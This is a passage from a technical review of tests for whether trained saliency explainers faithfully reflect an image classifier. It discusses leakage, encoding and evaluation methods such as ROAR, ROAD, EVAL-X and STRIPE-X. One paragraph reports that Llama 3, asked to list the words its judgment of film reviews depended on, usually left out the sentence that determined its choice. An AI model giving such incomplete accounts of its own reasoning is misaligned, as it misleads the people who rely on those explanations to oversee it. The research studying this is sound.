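On the digits, this raised the surrogate's accuracy from 56.9% for BASE-X to 86.7%. REAL-X's own partner was still about 7 points more accurate than the surrogate, although both had learned from random masks. The explainer may have exploited mistakes that only its partner made. REAL-X also marked more irrelevant inputs than INVASE. On the first artificial dataset, they made up 10.7% of its marks, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to rank the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the marked areas were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X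 had an average rank of 1.08 out of 4. This is strong evidence that its heatmaps made sense to radiologists, but it doesn't show that they were faithful to a network.

Hide&Seek keeps joint training but changes what fills the unmarked inputs. For each input x_j with mask value m_j, the partner receives

z_j = m_j x_j + (1 − m_j) x̂_j,

where x̂_j is a random value drawn from those the input normally takes. If the explainer leaves out the temperature, the partner receives another plausible temperature instead of a blank, so it can't easily tell that anything is missing. Hide&Seek's median rate of marking the eleventh input was 100% on the artificial datasets, and the average stayed above 99.4% when the inputs were strongly correlated. It also trained much faster than REAL-X. On correlated credit card data with artificial labels, however, up to 39% of the inputs it marked were irrelevant.

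Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage would be impossible if the replacements came from the right distribution given the visible inputs. This holds when the set of marked inputs is fixed, but an explainer chooses it after processing the whole input. Suppose the input includes two coin flips unrelated to the label, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The explainer knows the label and marks a coin that matches it if there is one, and a fresh flip replaces the other. The two coins then agree half the time, and when they do, they match the label 75% of the time. The partner can therefore guess the label correctly 62.5% of the time, even though the original flips carried no information about it. Training would normally lead the explainer to mark an input that determines the label, but random replacement alone doesn't prevent it from encoding the label in its choice of inputs.

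For pictures, replacement pixels drawn independently would often look like noise next to the real ones, and a partner could learn to recognise where the noise stops. Hide&Seek tested handwritten 3s and 8s and found sensible regions, such as the arcs on the left that distinguish an 8 from a 3, but had no known correct heatmaps to compare them with.

### What freezing prevents and what it leaves open

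A frozen classifier can't learn a private code, because its weights don't change. Marking the top-left pixel for every "3" achieves nothing unless the classifier already treats that pixel as evidence of a 3. The adversarial masks described earlier use responses the classifier already has, but the explainer has to find them.

The explainer can still choose the answer itself and then show the classifier the evidence for it. Suppose a picture labelled "cat" contains a dog and a cat, and the classifier gives "dog" 60% and "cat" 40%. An explainer trained with human labels can recognise the cat and mark only that. Given the masked picture, the classifier might then give "cat" 95%. The explainer chose between the animals and the classifier only recognised what was left, even though the heatmap looks like an explanation of a confident answer. If a classifier is more accurate on masked pictures than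 on whole ones, this may be the reason, although removing distracting background can have the same effect.

This is prediction-based encoding, and it can work even with weak evidence. An explainer that has recognised a 3 could mark a pixel that makes "3" the surrogate's most likely answer, though with a probability of only 20%. If every digit had such a pixel, the surrogate could be highly accurate on single pixels without being confident about any of them. The cross entropy would still be high (1.61 for a probability of 20%), so a training loss based on probabilities discourages this encoding more than one based on accuracy would.

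Freezing also doesn't ensure that the heatmap includes control-flow features. Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to marking one feature and tested it on data like the three-bit example. On at least 80% of the inputs, it followed the marginal pattern, marking the bit that c pointed to and leaving c out. They also tested it on pictures made of four patches, two coloured and two showing a cat or a dog. The colour of one patch determined which animal gave the label. In every picture, REAL-X marked that animal and left out the colour. REAL-X is free only of leakage through private codes, although Ellinson and colleagues describe it as free of leakage. When it can mark just one patch, marking the animal lowers the loss more than marking the colour does, so the training objective favours encoding.

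The fill value can also let the explainer leave a control-flow feature out of the heatmap. Suppose a frozen classifier follows the three-bit rule, and the experimenter replaces every hidden bit with 0. When c is 0, hiding it changes nothing, so the explainer can mark b alone. When c is 1, hiding it makes the classifier follow b instead of a, so the explainer has to mark c unless the output stays the same anyway. The heatmap can therefore omit c at least half the time. Switch features can be omitted in the same way in joint training, but here the classifier doesn't have to learn a code.

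Encoding can arise without training an explainer. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and select the words its judgment depended on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap them. The prompt asked for every word that had influenced the selection. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

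### Explainers that receive the label

An explainer that receives the true label doesn't have to work out the answer. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call the resulting problem label leakage in *Don't be fooled*. It affects methods that produce a separate heatmap for each class, including SHAP, Grad-CAM and FastSHAP. Such a heatmap gives low scores to evidence against the chosen class, so someone who looks only at the highest-scoring parts may judge that class more likely than the whole input justifies.

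Their example is a hospital note that contains the phrase "denies chest pain" and gives a patient a 55% chance of readmission. If an explanation for "readmitted" leaves out "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%. Suppose an explanation for "not readmitted" can also raise that outcome's probability to 80%. If the explainer always receives the true outcome, the words it marks give that outcome a probability of 80% every time. The whole note gives the true outcome an average probability of only 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%. The extra accuracy comes from the label the explainer received.

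Jethani and colleagues prove that the part of an input that a heatmap marks can predict the label better than the whole input only if the explanation depends on the true label. Basing the explanation on the classifier's top class prevents this on average, but the heatmap can still make that class look more certain than it is.

Seven class-specific methods were tested on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When given the true label, many produced subsets that predicted it better than the full input did, on all three datasets. Some of this improvement could come from errors in the surrogate that scored the subsets. Two methods that can't leak the label also scored slightly above the full input in some cases, which gives an idea of how large those errors are. The class-specific methods exceeded the full input by more, so leakage probably accounts for most of their improvement.

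The two methods that can't leak are their proposed remedies, SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL. They value a set of visible features by how closely it reproduces all the class probabilities:

v(S) = −KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S)).

In the hospital example, omitting "denies" raises the score for "readmitted" from 0.55 to 0.80, so a class-specific method treats the omission as an improvement. The new value falls from 0 to −0.16 because the probabilities now differ from those for the whole note.

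The remedies were not consistently better than the class-specific methods when those methods used the predicted class. Each score is the average log-probability that the surrogate gave the true label as more of the top-ranked features became visible, so higher is better. On retinal photographs, FastSHAP-KL scored −1.400 and ordinary FastSHAP scored −1.851, but on hospital notes, LIME scored −0.614, slightly ahead of SHAP-KL at −0.618.

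Jethani and colleagues also defend class-specific heatmaps for questions about one fixed class. For example, a chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make a model predict that it stops bacterial growth. The chemist asks for that same class for every molecule, so the class can't reveal anything about a particular one. Leakage becomes a problem when the class varies from case to case and the explainer receives the right one.

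### Explainers trained on target heatmaps

Training an explainer to copy target heatmaps does not reward it for encoding the label in an arbitrary pattern, because no network has to predict the label from its output. A heatmap that marked a single pixel to stand for "3" would differ from the target and raise the loss.

The explainer can classify the picture itself and draw the heatmap that usually goes with that class. Targets from the program that drew the pictures reward this, because they don't depend on the classifier. If the targets come from a slow attribution method applied to the classifier, the explainer also has to predict the classifier's mistakes. But when these are rare, the explainer's own classification can be a good enough substitute for the classifier's in most pictures.

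The targets may also be encoding. Suppose a frozen classifier follows the three-bit rule, and the experimenter makes each target by flipping one bit at a time and marking the bits whose flips change the classifier's output. If all three bits are 1, flipping a changes the output from 0.9 to 0.1. Flipping c makes the classifier use b instead of a, but b is also 1, so the output stays the same and the target marks only a. If a and c are 1 and b is 0, flipping either a or c changes the output, so the target marks both.

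The classifier always uses c to choose which bit to follow, but half the targets leave c out because a and b are equal half the time. These targets meet the definition of encoding even before an explainer trains on them. When the target marks only a, and a is 1, the classifier's output is always 0.9, while the value of a alone supports a prediction of only 0.7. An explainer that copied the targets perfectly would leave out c in the same cases. Shapley values based on the same flips don't solve the problem. When all three bits are 1, they give a and b 0.4 each and c exactly 0, because c raises the output in some combinations and lowers it by the same amount in others.

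## Tests that tell a faithful explainer from one that solves the task

On most pictures, an explainer that recognises the object by itself can draw the same heatmap as one that shows what the classifier used. An experimenter can tell them apart by scoring the heatmaps without giving credit for information carried by the choice of pixels, or by changing the classifier and checking whether the heatmaps change with it. Scoring takes less work but is a narrower test.

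### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a plain deletion test can mislead. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, not from lost information.

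Their remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. They rank the pixels of every training and test picture by importance, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks from random weights on the result. A faster drop in accuracy indicates better heatmaps. They train five networks per setting to average out chance, so testing one explainer at five levels takes 25 training runs. By this measure, three common methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, did no better than ranking the pixels at random.

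As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is a different model from the frozen classifier. In the earlier example, a shape and a coloured corner each indicate the class, and the classifier uses only the corner. When ROAR removes the corner, the new network learns the shape instead and still reaches 100% accuracy. The faithful heatmap therefore gets the worst possible score, as does a heatmap of the shape.

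Retraining also lets the new network learn to predict the class from the holes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the class is whether an object is on the left or the right. A sensible heatmap marks the object. After ROAR removes the object, a retrained network can still tell the class from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap scores badly.

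If the experimenter keeps the marked pixels and removes the rest, a readable code raises the score instead of lowering it. This is the greater danger with trained explainers. The explainer that conveyed a digit by the position of a single pixel would get a nearly perfect score, because a retrained network could learn which digit each position stands for, just as the explainer's partner did.

ROAR also fails to detect a missing control-flow feature, as Puli and colleagues prove with a three-bit example. The label follows bit a when bit c is 1 and bit b when c is 0, and the explainer marks only the bit that c selects. Without that bit, the other two give no information about the label, so the retrained network's cross entropy rises to 0.693, the value for a coin flip. It would also be 0.693 if the explainer had marked c as well.

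### ROAD and the shape of the hole

Rong and colleagues separate what the remaining pixels reveal from what the mask reveals. Let C be the class, M the mask and X′ the picture after removal and filling. Then

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′).

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class from the altered picture. It equals the information in the pixels once the mask is known, plus the information in the mask, minus whatever the mask would add beyond the altered picture. If the object's side determines the class and the mask removes the object completely, the pixel term is 0 bits and the mask term is 1 bit. A plain grey fill shows where the mask is, so the last term is 0 and the whole bit leaks. If nobody could tell where the fill was, the last term would be 1 bit and nothing would leak.

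To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network to classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 from their masks alone, without any pixel values. With masks from one gradient-based method, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for whole pictures. A mask's outline can reveal the class even if the explainer isn't encoding the class in it, but a test based on retraining can still measure mostly outlines.

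ROAD, short for remove and debias, makes removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving 1/6 to each direct neighbour and 1/12 to each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. If some neighbours are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. With a fixed fill, eight attribution methods were ranked in unrelated orders depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With ROAD's fill, the correlation was 0.61.

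The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal, so ROAD skips it and takes 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Skipping retraining also matters for a frozen-classifier experiment because ROAD scores the classifier under study instead of a replacement, and a frozen classifier can't learn a code.

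ROAD still can't show that a control-flow feature is missing. Suppose *c* is 1, and a deletion test replaces *a* with a random bit. The frozen classifier follows the random bit and is right half the time. If the test also replaces *c*, the classifier's accuracy doesn't change.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) report in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both tests also give better scores to blurry heatmaps. Blurring a finished heatmap uses neither the picture nor the classifier, so it can't add information about the classifier. Yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. This is probably because a blurred heatmap removes pixels in more solid blocks, which are harder to guess from their surroundings than scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network kept 62% accuracy after losing a random 90% of the pixels, but only 5% after losing a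 single random rectangle of the same area.

Trained explainers tend to produce solid regions, partly because of their smoothness penalties, so they start with an advantage over gradient methods that produce speckled heatmaps. A random ranking of pixels is therefore too weak a control. A better control would be the same explainer's heatmap for a different picture, which has a similar shape but is unrelated to the picture being tested. This follows from Song and colleagues' argument, but nobody seems to have published results using this control for a trained explainer.

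### EVAL-X and STRIPE-X

EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced along with REAL-X, avoids codes by using a surrogate classifier trained only on random masks. The score is the average log-probability that the surrogate gives the label:

EVAL-X = E[ln q(y | x_v)],

where x_v stands for the values of the marked pixels and q for the surrogate's probability. For a frozen classifier, y again comes from the classifier's own output. One surrogate is enough for any number of explainers, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

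In the three-bit example, each score is the negative of the earlier cross entropy for a predictor that uses only the values. Marking c and the bit it points to scores −0.325, marking only that bit scores −0.441, and always marking c scores −0.693.

That last result is a problem because an explainer that always marks c encodes nothing, yet it scores below one that does encode. Puli and colleagues call EVAL-X a weak detector, meaning that encoding explanations cannot get the best possible score. A strong detector would score every encoding explanation below every non-encoding one. If an explainer's EVAL-X score matches the score for whole pictures, and the surrogate is accurate, the experimenter can rule out encoding. A lower score doesn't show whether the explainer encodes, and most small masks will score lower because they leave out some of the evidence.

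STRIPE-X closes this gap by subtracting a measure of encoding. The measure, called ENCODE-METER, is the information that E_v, the indicator that the explainer marks exactly the set v, gives about the label once the pixel values are known:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · E[I(E_v; y | x_v)].

For the explainer that marks only a or b, this can be worked out by hand. Given the value of a, the label has an entropy of 0.611 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Learning whether the explainer marked a reveals c, which lowers the average entropy to 0.509, so the measure is 0.102. For the other two explainers it is 0, because c is among the marked bits and already reveals which set the explainer chose. With α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues use, the scores are:

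| Marked bits | ROAR (loss after retraining) | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit it points to | 0.693 | −0.325 | −0.325 |
| Only the bit it points to | 0.693 | −0.441 | −2.476 |
| Always c | 0.509 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Higher is better in every column. In this example, any α above about 2.5 would rank the encoding explainer last. An explanation without encoding can't score below the value for guessing from the class frequencies, here −0.693, so a lower STRIPE-X score is a sign of encoding.

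Puli and colleagues then scored five explanations of the pictures made of two coloured patches and two animals, in which one colour determines which animal gives the label:

| What the explanation marks | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position stands for the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
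| The patch that best suggests the label on its own | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal the colour points to | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69 and both non-encoding ones above it. It also flags REAL-X as encoding on these images, where the trained explainer had learned to leave out the colour.

The margins are narrow, though. The estimated amount of encoding is the difference between the last two columns divided by 20. It is 0.023 for the explanation that leaves out the colour and 0.002 for the one in the top row, where the true value is 0. If the estimate for the top row had been too high by about 0.018, STRIPE-X would have rejected a correct explanation. Puli and colleagues warn that a large α amplifies such errors, while a small one lets some encoding explanations through.

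Estimating STRIPE-X requires training the surrogate and a second network, which predicts from the visible values, with and without the label, whether the explainer would have marked exactly that set. The second network is practical when an explainer chooses one patch out of four. With 196 regions, possible masks far outnumber pictures, so most masks occur only once and the network has almost nothing to learn from. An experimenter could group similar masks first, but this could hide a code that depends on small differences between them.

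All of these scores can also miss a heatmap that marks the wrong feature, if that feature predicts the classifier's answer. If a classifier uses the coloured corner but the heatmap marks the shape, the surrogate can predict the classifier's answer perfectly from the shape. EVAL-X then gives the heatmap the highest score, and STRIPE-X subtracts nothing, because the choice of pixels adds no information beyond the shape itself. Finding this error requires changing the classifier.

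### Randomising the classifier's weights

The best-known test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The experimenter replaces the classifier's trained weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compares the new heatmaps with the old. For example, a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂). New weights give a new gradient, so an explanation that stays the same can't be describing the model.

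A trained explainer that receives only the picture will fail this test even if it described the original classifier perfectly. Its heatmap depends only on the picture and its own weights, and the test changes neither, so the heatmap stays the same. *P-TAME* (2025), an explainer that reads the features of a separate, frozen auxiliary classifier, will also fail as long as the class to explain stays the same.

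The experimenter should keep the explained class fixed when comparing heatmaps from before and after randomising the classifier's weights. If the explainer receives the classifier's top class as an input, randomisation will usually change that class, and the heatmap may change only because it now explains "teapot" instead of "beagle".

Retraining the explainer against the randomised classifier makes the test meaningful, but how much it reveals depends on the training signal. With targets from the program that drew the pictures, the retrained explainer would learn the same heatmaps as before, showing that the classifier never affected them. With a masked-image loss, a random network gives the explainer almost nothing useful to learn, so the heatmaps would almost certainly change. Nearly any explainer trained with this loss would pass, including one that had only learned to find the main object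 when trained against a good classifier.

Explainers that take the classifier's hidden layers as input pass the randomisation test without retraining, for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. *T-TAME* (2024) combines the hidden layers of a frozen classifier into a heatmap. Randomising the classifier layer by layer degraded the heatmaps, which the paper treats as the desired result. But it also turned the explainer's input into noise, and a network given noise instead of its usual input will produce different output whatever it has learned. If an explainer used the classifier's fur detectors to outline bears when the classifier relied on snow, its heatmaps would degrade in the same way. Randomising the explainer's own weights also degraded T-TAME's heatmaps, which shows that training the explainer had an effect but not that it learned the right thing.

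Phang and colleagues ran the test on explainers that read a ResNet-50's hidden layers, and the heatmaps became less similar as they randomised more layers. They also compared heatmaps for an ordinary classifier with heatmaps for one trained on shuffled labels. For the explainer trained with a fixed classifier, the rank correlation between the two was −0.069 ignoring the signs of the values and 0.037 with the signs included. This comparison is better evidence than randomising layers, since both classifiers are trained networks with organised features. But a classifier that has memorised random labels need not represent whole objects, so an explainer that only used the classifier's features to locate objects could also produce different heatmaps for the two classifiers.

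The explainer trained against continually changing classifiers also passed, even though it looks for every region that some classifier could use. On ROAR it did better than the explainer trained against the fixed classifier. These two tests therefore don't measure faithfulness to one particular network.

### An explainer without the classifier as a baseline

A faithfulness score means little without knowing how high an explainer could score without access to the classifier. Hooker and colleagues included two such rankings, one random and one from an edge filter. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used random noise, a blob in the centre and an edge map as controls for their detector of AI-generated photographs. They accept a heatmap only if deleting what it marks lowers the detector's score more than deleting what the best control marks, and the confidence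 interval for the difference is entirely above zero.

Kuturin and colleagues compared 17 heatmaps with the random control on their final detector. Twelve beat the control on edited photographs and eight beat it on fully generated ones. They could not measure an advantage for any heatmap on an earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. A heatmap has little to explain if the classifier hardly responds to the pictures, so it helps to check the classifier's responses before ranking explainers on it. Kuturin and colleagues add that beating a control is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

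These controls are too easy for a trained explainer, which may have a powerful pre-trained encoder. An edge filter doesn't show what that encoder could do on its own. The appropriate baseline is a second explainer with the same architecture and training images but no access to the classifier under study. It could learn from outlines drawn by people or from a different classifier. It could also be trained against a random network, but that would make a weak baseline because the explainer would learn so little.

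Yoshikawa and colleagues came close to testing such a baseline. They trained an explainer on heatmaps for ImageNet, then gave it only the class names of ten other image datasets, with no training on those datasets or their classifiers. It was more faithful than random heatmaps in 38 of 40 comparisons. Their main method combines an explanation skill learned elsewhere with each classifier's own weights. On a separate measure, agreement with reference heatmaps, it did better than this explainer in 37 of 40 comparisons. So access to the classifier seems to help, but an explainer without it still beats random heatmaps on faithfulness almost every time.

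The literature seems to lack a matched baseline for masked-image training. An experimenter would train a network of the same design to outline the labelled object, score its masks on the frozen classifier, and report only the difference between the explainer's score and this network's score as evidence of faithfulness. If Schinagl and colleagues' explainer had a combined deletion and insertion score of 0.715 and an object outliner with the same encoder had 0.68, only 0.035 of the explainer's score would need an explanation involving the classifier. The 0.68 is hypothetical, and the true figure could be much lower.

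### Moving an explainer to another classifier

Schinagl and colleagues provide something close to the missing number with their transfer test between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. They also ran it on MDA, which optimises a heatmap for each picture separately. The numbers are insertion minus deletion on correctly classified pictures:

| Heatmaps made for | Scored on ViT-B/16 | Scored on ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
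| ViT-B/16, trained explainer | 0.715 | 0.683 |
| ViT-B/32, trained explainer | 0.650 | 0.723 |
| ViT-B/16, MDA | 0.624 | 0.612 |
| ViT-B/32, MDA | 0.473 | 0.708 |

Each trained explainer does best on its own classifier, so it has learned something specific to that classifier. The average advantage over the explainer made for the other classifier is about 0.05, compared with about 0.12 for MDA.

On ViT-B/16, the explainer trained for a different classifier also scores higher (0.650) than MDA, which optimises its heatmaps for ViT-B/16 itself (0.624). On ViT-B/32, MDA scores higher, at 0.708 compared with 0.683 for the transferred explainer.

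MDA's larger losses may arise because the classifiers rely on somewhat different evidence, which MDA picks up and the trained explainers smooth over, or because MDA exploits quirks of each network that don't affect the other. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The transferred explainer improved from 0.650 to 0.739 after three gradient steps on each picture against ViT-B/16, so the classifier's gradients supplied something it had been missing, but that could also be either evidence or quirks.

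The two transformers in this experiment are closely related and may well rely on similar evidence. If they do, faithful heatmaps for them would also be similar, so good transfer could come from either a faithful explainer or one that only finds objects. The experiment would distinguish between these explainers if the experimenter knew that the classifiers used different evidence.

### Two classifiers that disagree about the evidence

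The experimenter can build such a pair using the pictures with a shape and a coloured corner. One classifier trains on versions with random corner colours, so it has to use the shape. The other trains on versions with random shapes, so it has to use the corner colour. Both are always right on the original pictures. Before going further, the experimenter checks that the two classifiers give different answers, as they should, on pictures that combine the shape of one class with the corner colour of another.

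The experimenter then trains one explainer for each classifier, with the same architecture, pictures, labels and starting weights. Only the classifier differs, so any systematic difference between the heatmaps must come from the classifier. An explainer that solves the task by itself would produce the same heatmaps for both classifiers.

A simple score is the share of each heatmap that falls on the feature its classifier uses, averaged over the two explainers. If all the marks fall on one feature or the other, two faithful explainers score 1 and two identical heatmaps score 0.5, whichever feature they favour. If both heatmaps put 75% on the shape, for example, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging therefore removes the advantage that larger features have in tests against a fixed target. If the shares are 0.8 for the shape classifier and 0.4 for the corner classifier, the average of 0.6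 shows a slight dependence on the classifier, and the separate shares show a strong preference for shapes.

The swap would also reveal a surrogate that substitutes one cue for another. If both surrogates train on the original pictures, the two explainers may produce the same heatmaps even though the original classifiers have nothing in common.

Researchers have tested methods that explain one picture at a time on classifiers whose reasoning is known, as Kim and colleagues did with SMERF. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) tested existing explainers on a neural network trained on a real task, with guarantees about part of its inner workings, and found failures. They object to the usual practice of judging explanations on the assumption that the trained network behaves reasonably. A direct extension of this work would be to swap between equally accurate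 classifiers and train a new image explainer for each, but no one seems to have published such a test.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut is easier with photographs, because the experimenter only has to alter one class. Schinagl and colleagues added the white circle to pictures of sunglasses and fine-tuned the classifier for one pass through ImageNet. They chose sunglasses because the original classifier was often wrong about them, which left more room for the shortcut to influence its predictions.

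The test of the old explainer didn't show whether a new explainer, trained from the start against the altered classifier, would find the circle in one pass. Anyone who trains an explainer to audit a classifier needs to know this, and they could find out with one more training run.

An explainer might mark the circle for any classifier, because a white disc is conspicuous on a photograph, so marking it isn't enough to show faithfulness. The control is a second explainer, trained on the same altered pictures but against the original classifier, whose training didn't reward using the circle. If both explainers are faithful, the one for the altered classifier would mark the circle and the one for the original would not. The circle's position should also vary, or the explainer could learn to mark a fixed spot whenever it detects sunglasses. Testing on sunglasses without the circle would reveal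 this.

A planted shortcut tests a heatmap fairly only if it is confined to some region of the image. Kuturin and colleagues' first detector of generated photographs scored 0.9999 (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is best) because the real and generated photographs came in different file formats. After they converted the generated ones to the format of the real ones, the score fell to 0.7254. Compression leaves traces over the whole photograph, so no heatmap of regions could have shown that the detector relied on the file format.

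### Good localisation is not evidence of faithfulness

Most papers on trained explainers also report how well the heatmaps match boxes or outlines that people drew. But those people didn't use the classifier, so an explainer can match their drawings equally well without using it.

Methods with no access to the classifier often score best on these measures. A network trained on boxes drawn by people did better than Dabkowski and Gal's explainer. In Kuturin and colleagues' study, the heatmap that agreed best with the edited regions scored only as well as a blob in the centre of the picture.

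Even measures that use the classifier can have this flaw. Phang and colleagues cropped each picture to the box around the heatmap and calculated Dabkowski and Gal's crop score, for which lower is better. A box in the centre of every picture scored −0.09, better than the −0.03 of the best trained explainer they compared on the same pictures.

Bad localisation is also inconclusive. A heatmap may miss the polar bear because the classifier used the snow or because the explainer is poor. Once other tests have established that the heatmaps reflect what the classifier uses, localisation shows whether the classifier relies on the object.

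### A protocol in order of cost

An experimenter can start with tests that need no training and stop once the explainer fails a test that a faithful explainer must pass.

1. Check that the classifier responds when parts of the picture change. Then compare the explainer on ROAD with a random heatmap, a central blob, an edge map and its own heatmaps for other pictures, with confidence intervals. Repeat the comparison after blurring all the heatmaps equally. An explainer that doesn't beat these controls has shown no connection to the classifier.
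2. Collect pictures that separate the cues, such as bears on grass and snow without bears, along with pictures the classifier gets wrong. Find out from the classifier's answers which cue it follows, and check whether the heatmap marks that cue. This takes some work to assemble but almost no computation.
3. Train one surrogate on random masks and calculate EVAL-X, using the frozen classifier's outputs as labels. A score close to that for whole pictures makes encoding unlikely. If the score is lower and the explainer chooses from only a few possible masks, calculate STRIPE-X too.
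4. Train an explainer of the same design without the classifier, and another for a different classifier. Report how far the original explainer is ahead of both on the frozen classifier. Each additional explainer takes a full training run.
5. Plant a shortcut in a copy of the classifier, confirm that the copy uses it, and train a new explainer for the copy. Train a control explainer on the same pictures against the unaltered classifier. The shortcut should appear only in the heatmaps for the copy.
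6. Build two equally accurate classifiers that use different evidence, and train an explainer for each. If the heatmaps are the same, the explainer has learned the task and not the classifier.

ROAR takes more compute than most of these steps, with 25 training runs for a single explainer, and it tests networks other than the frozen one. Weight randomisation takes almost no compute for an explainer that reads hidden layers, and it is worth running because it can reveal a bug that makes the program ignore those layers.
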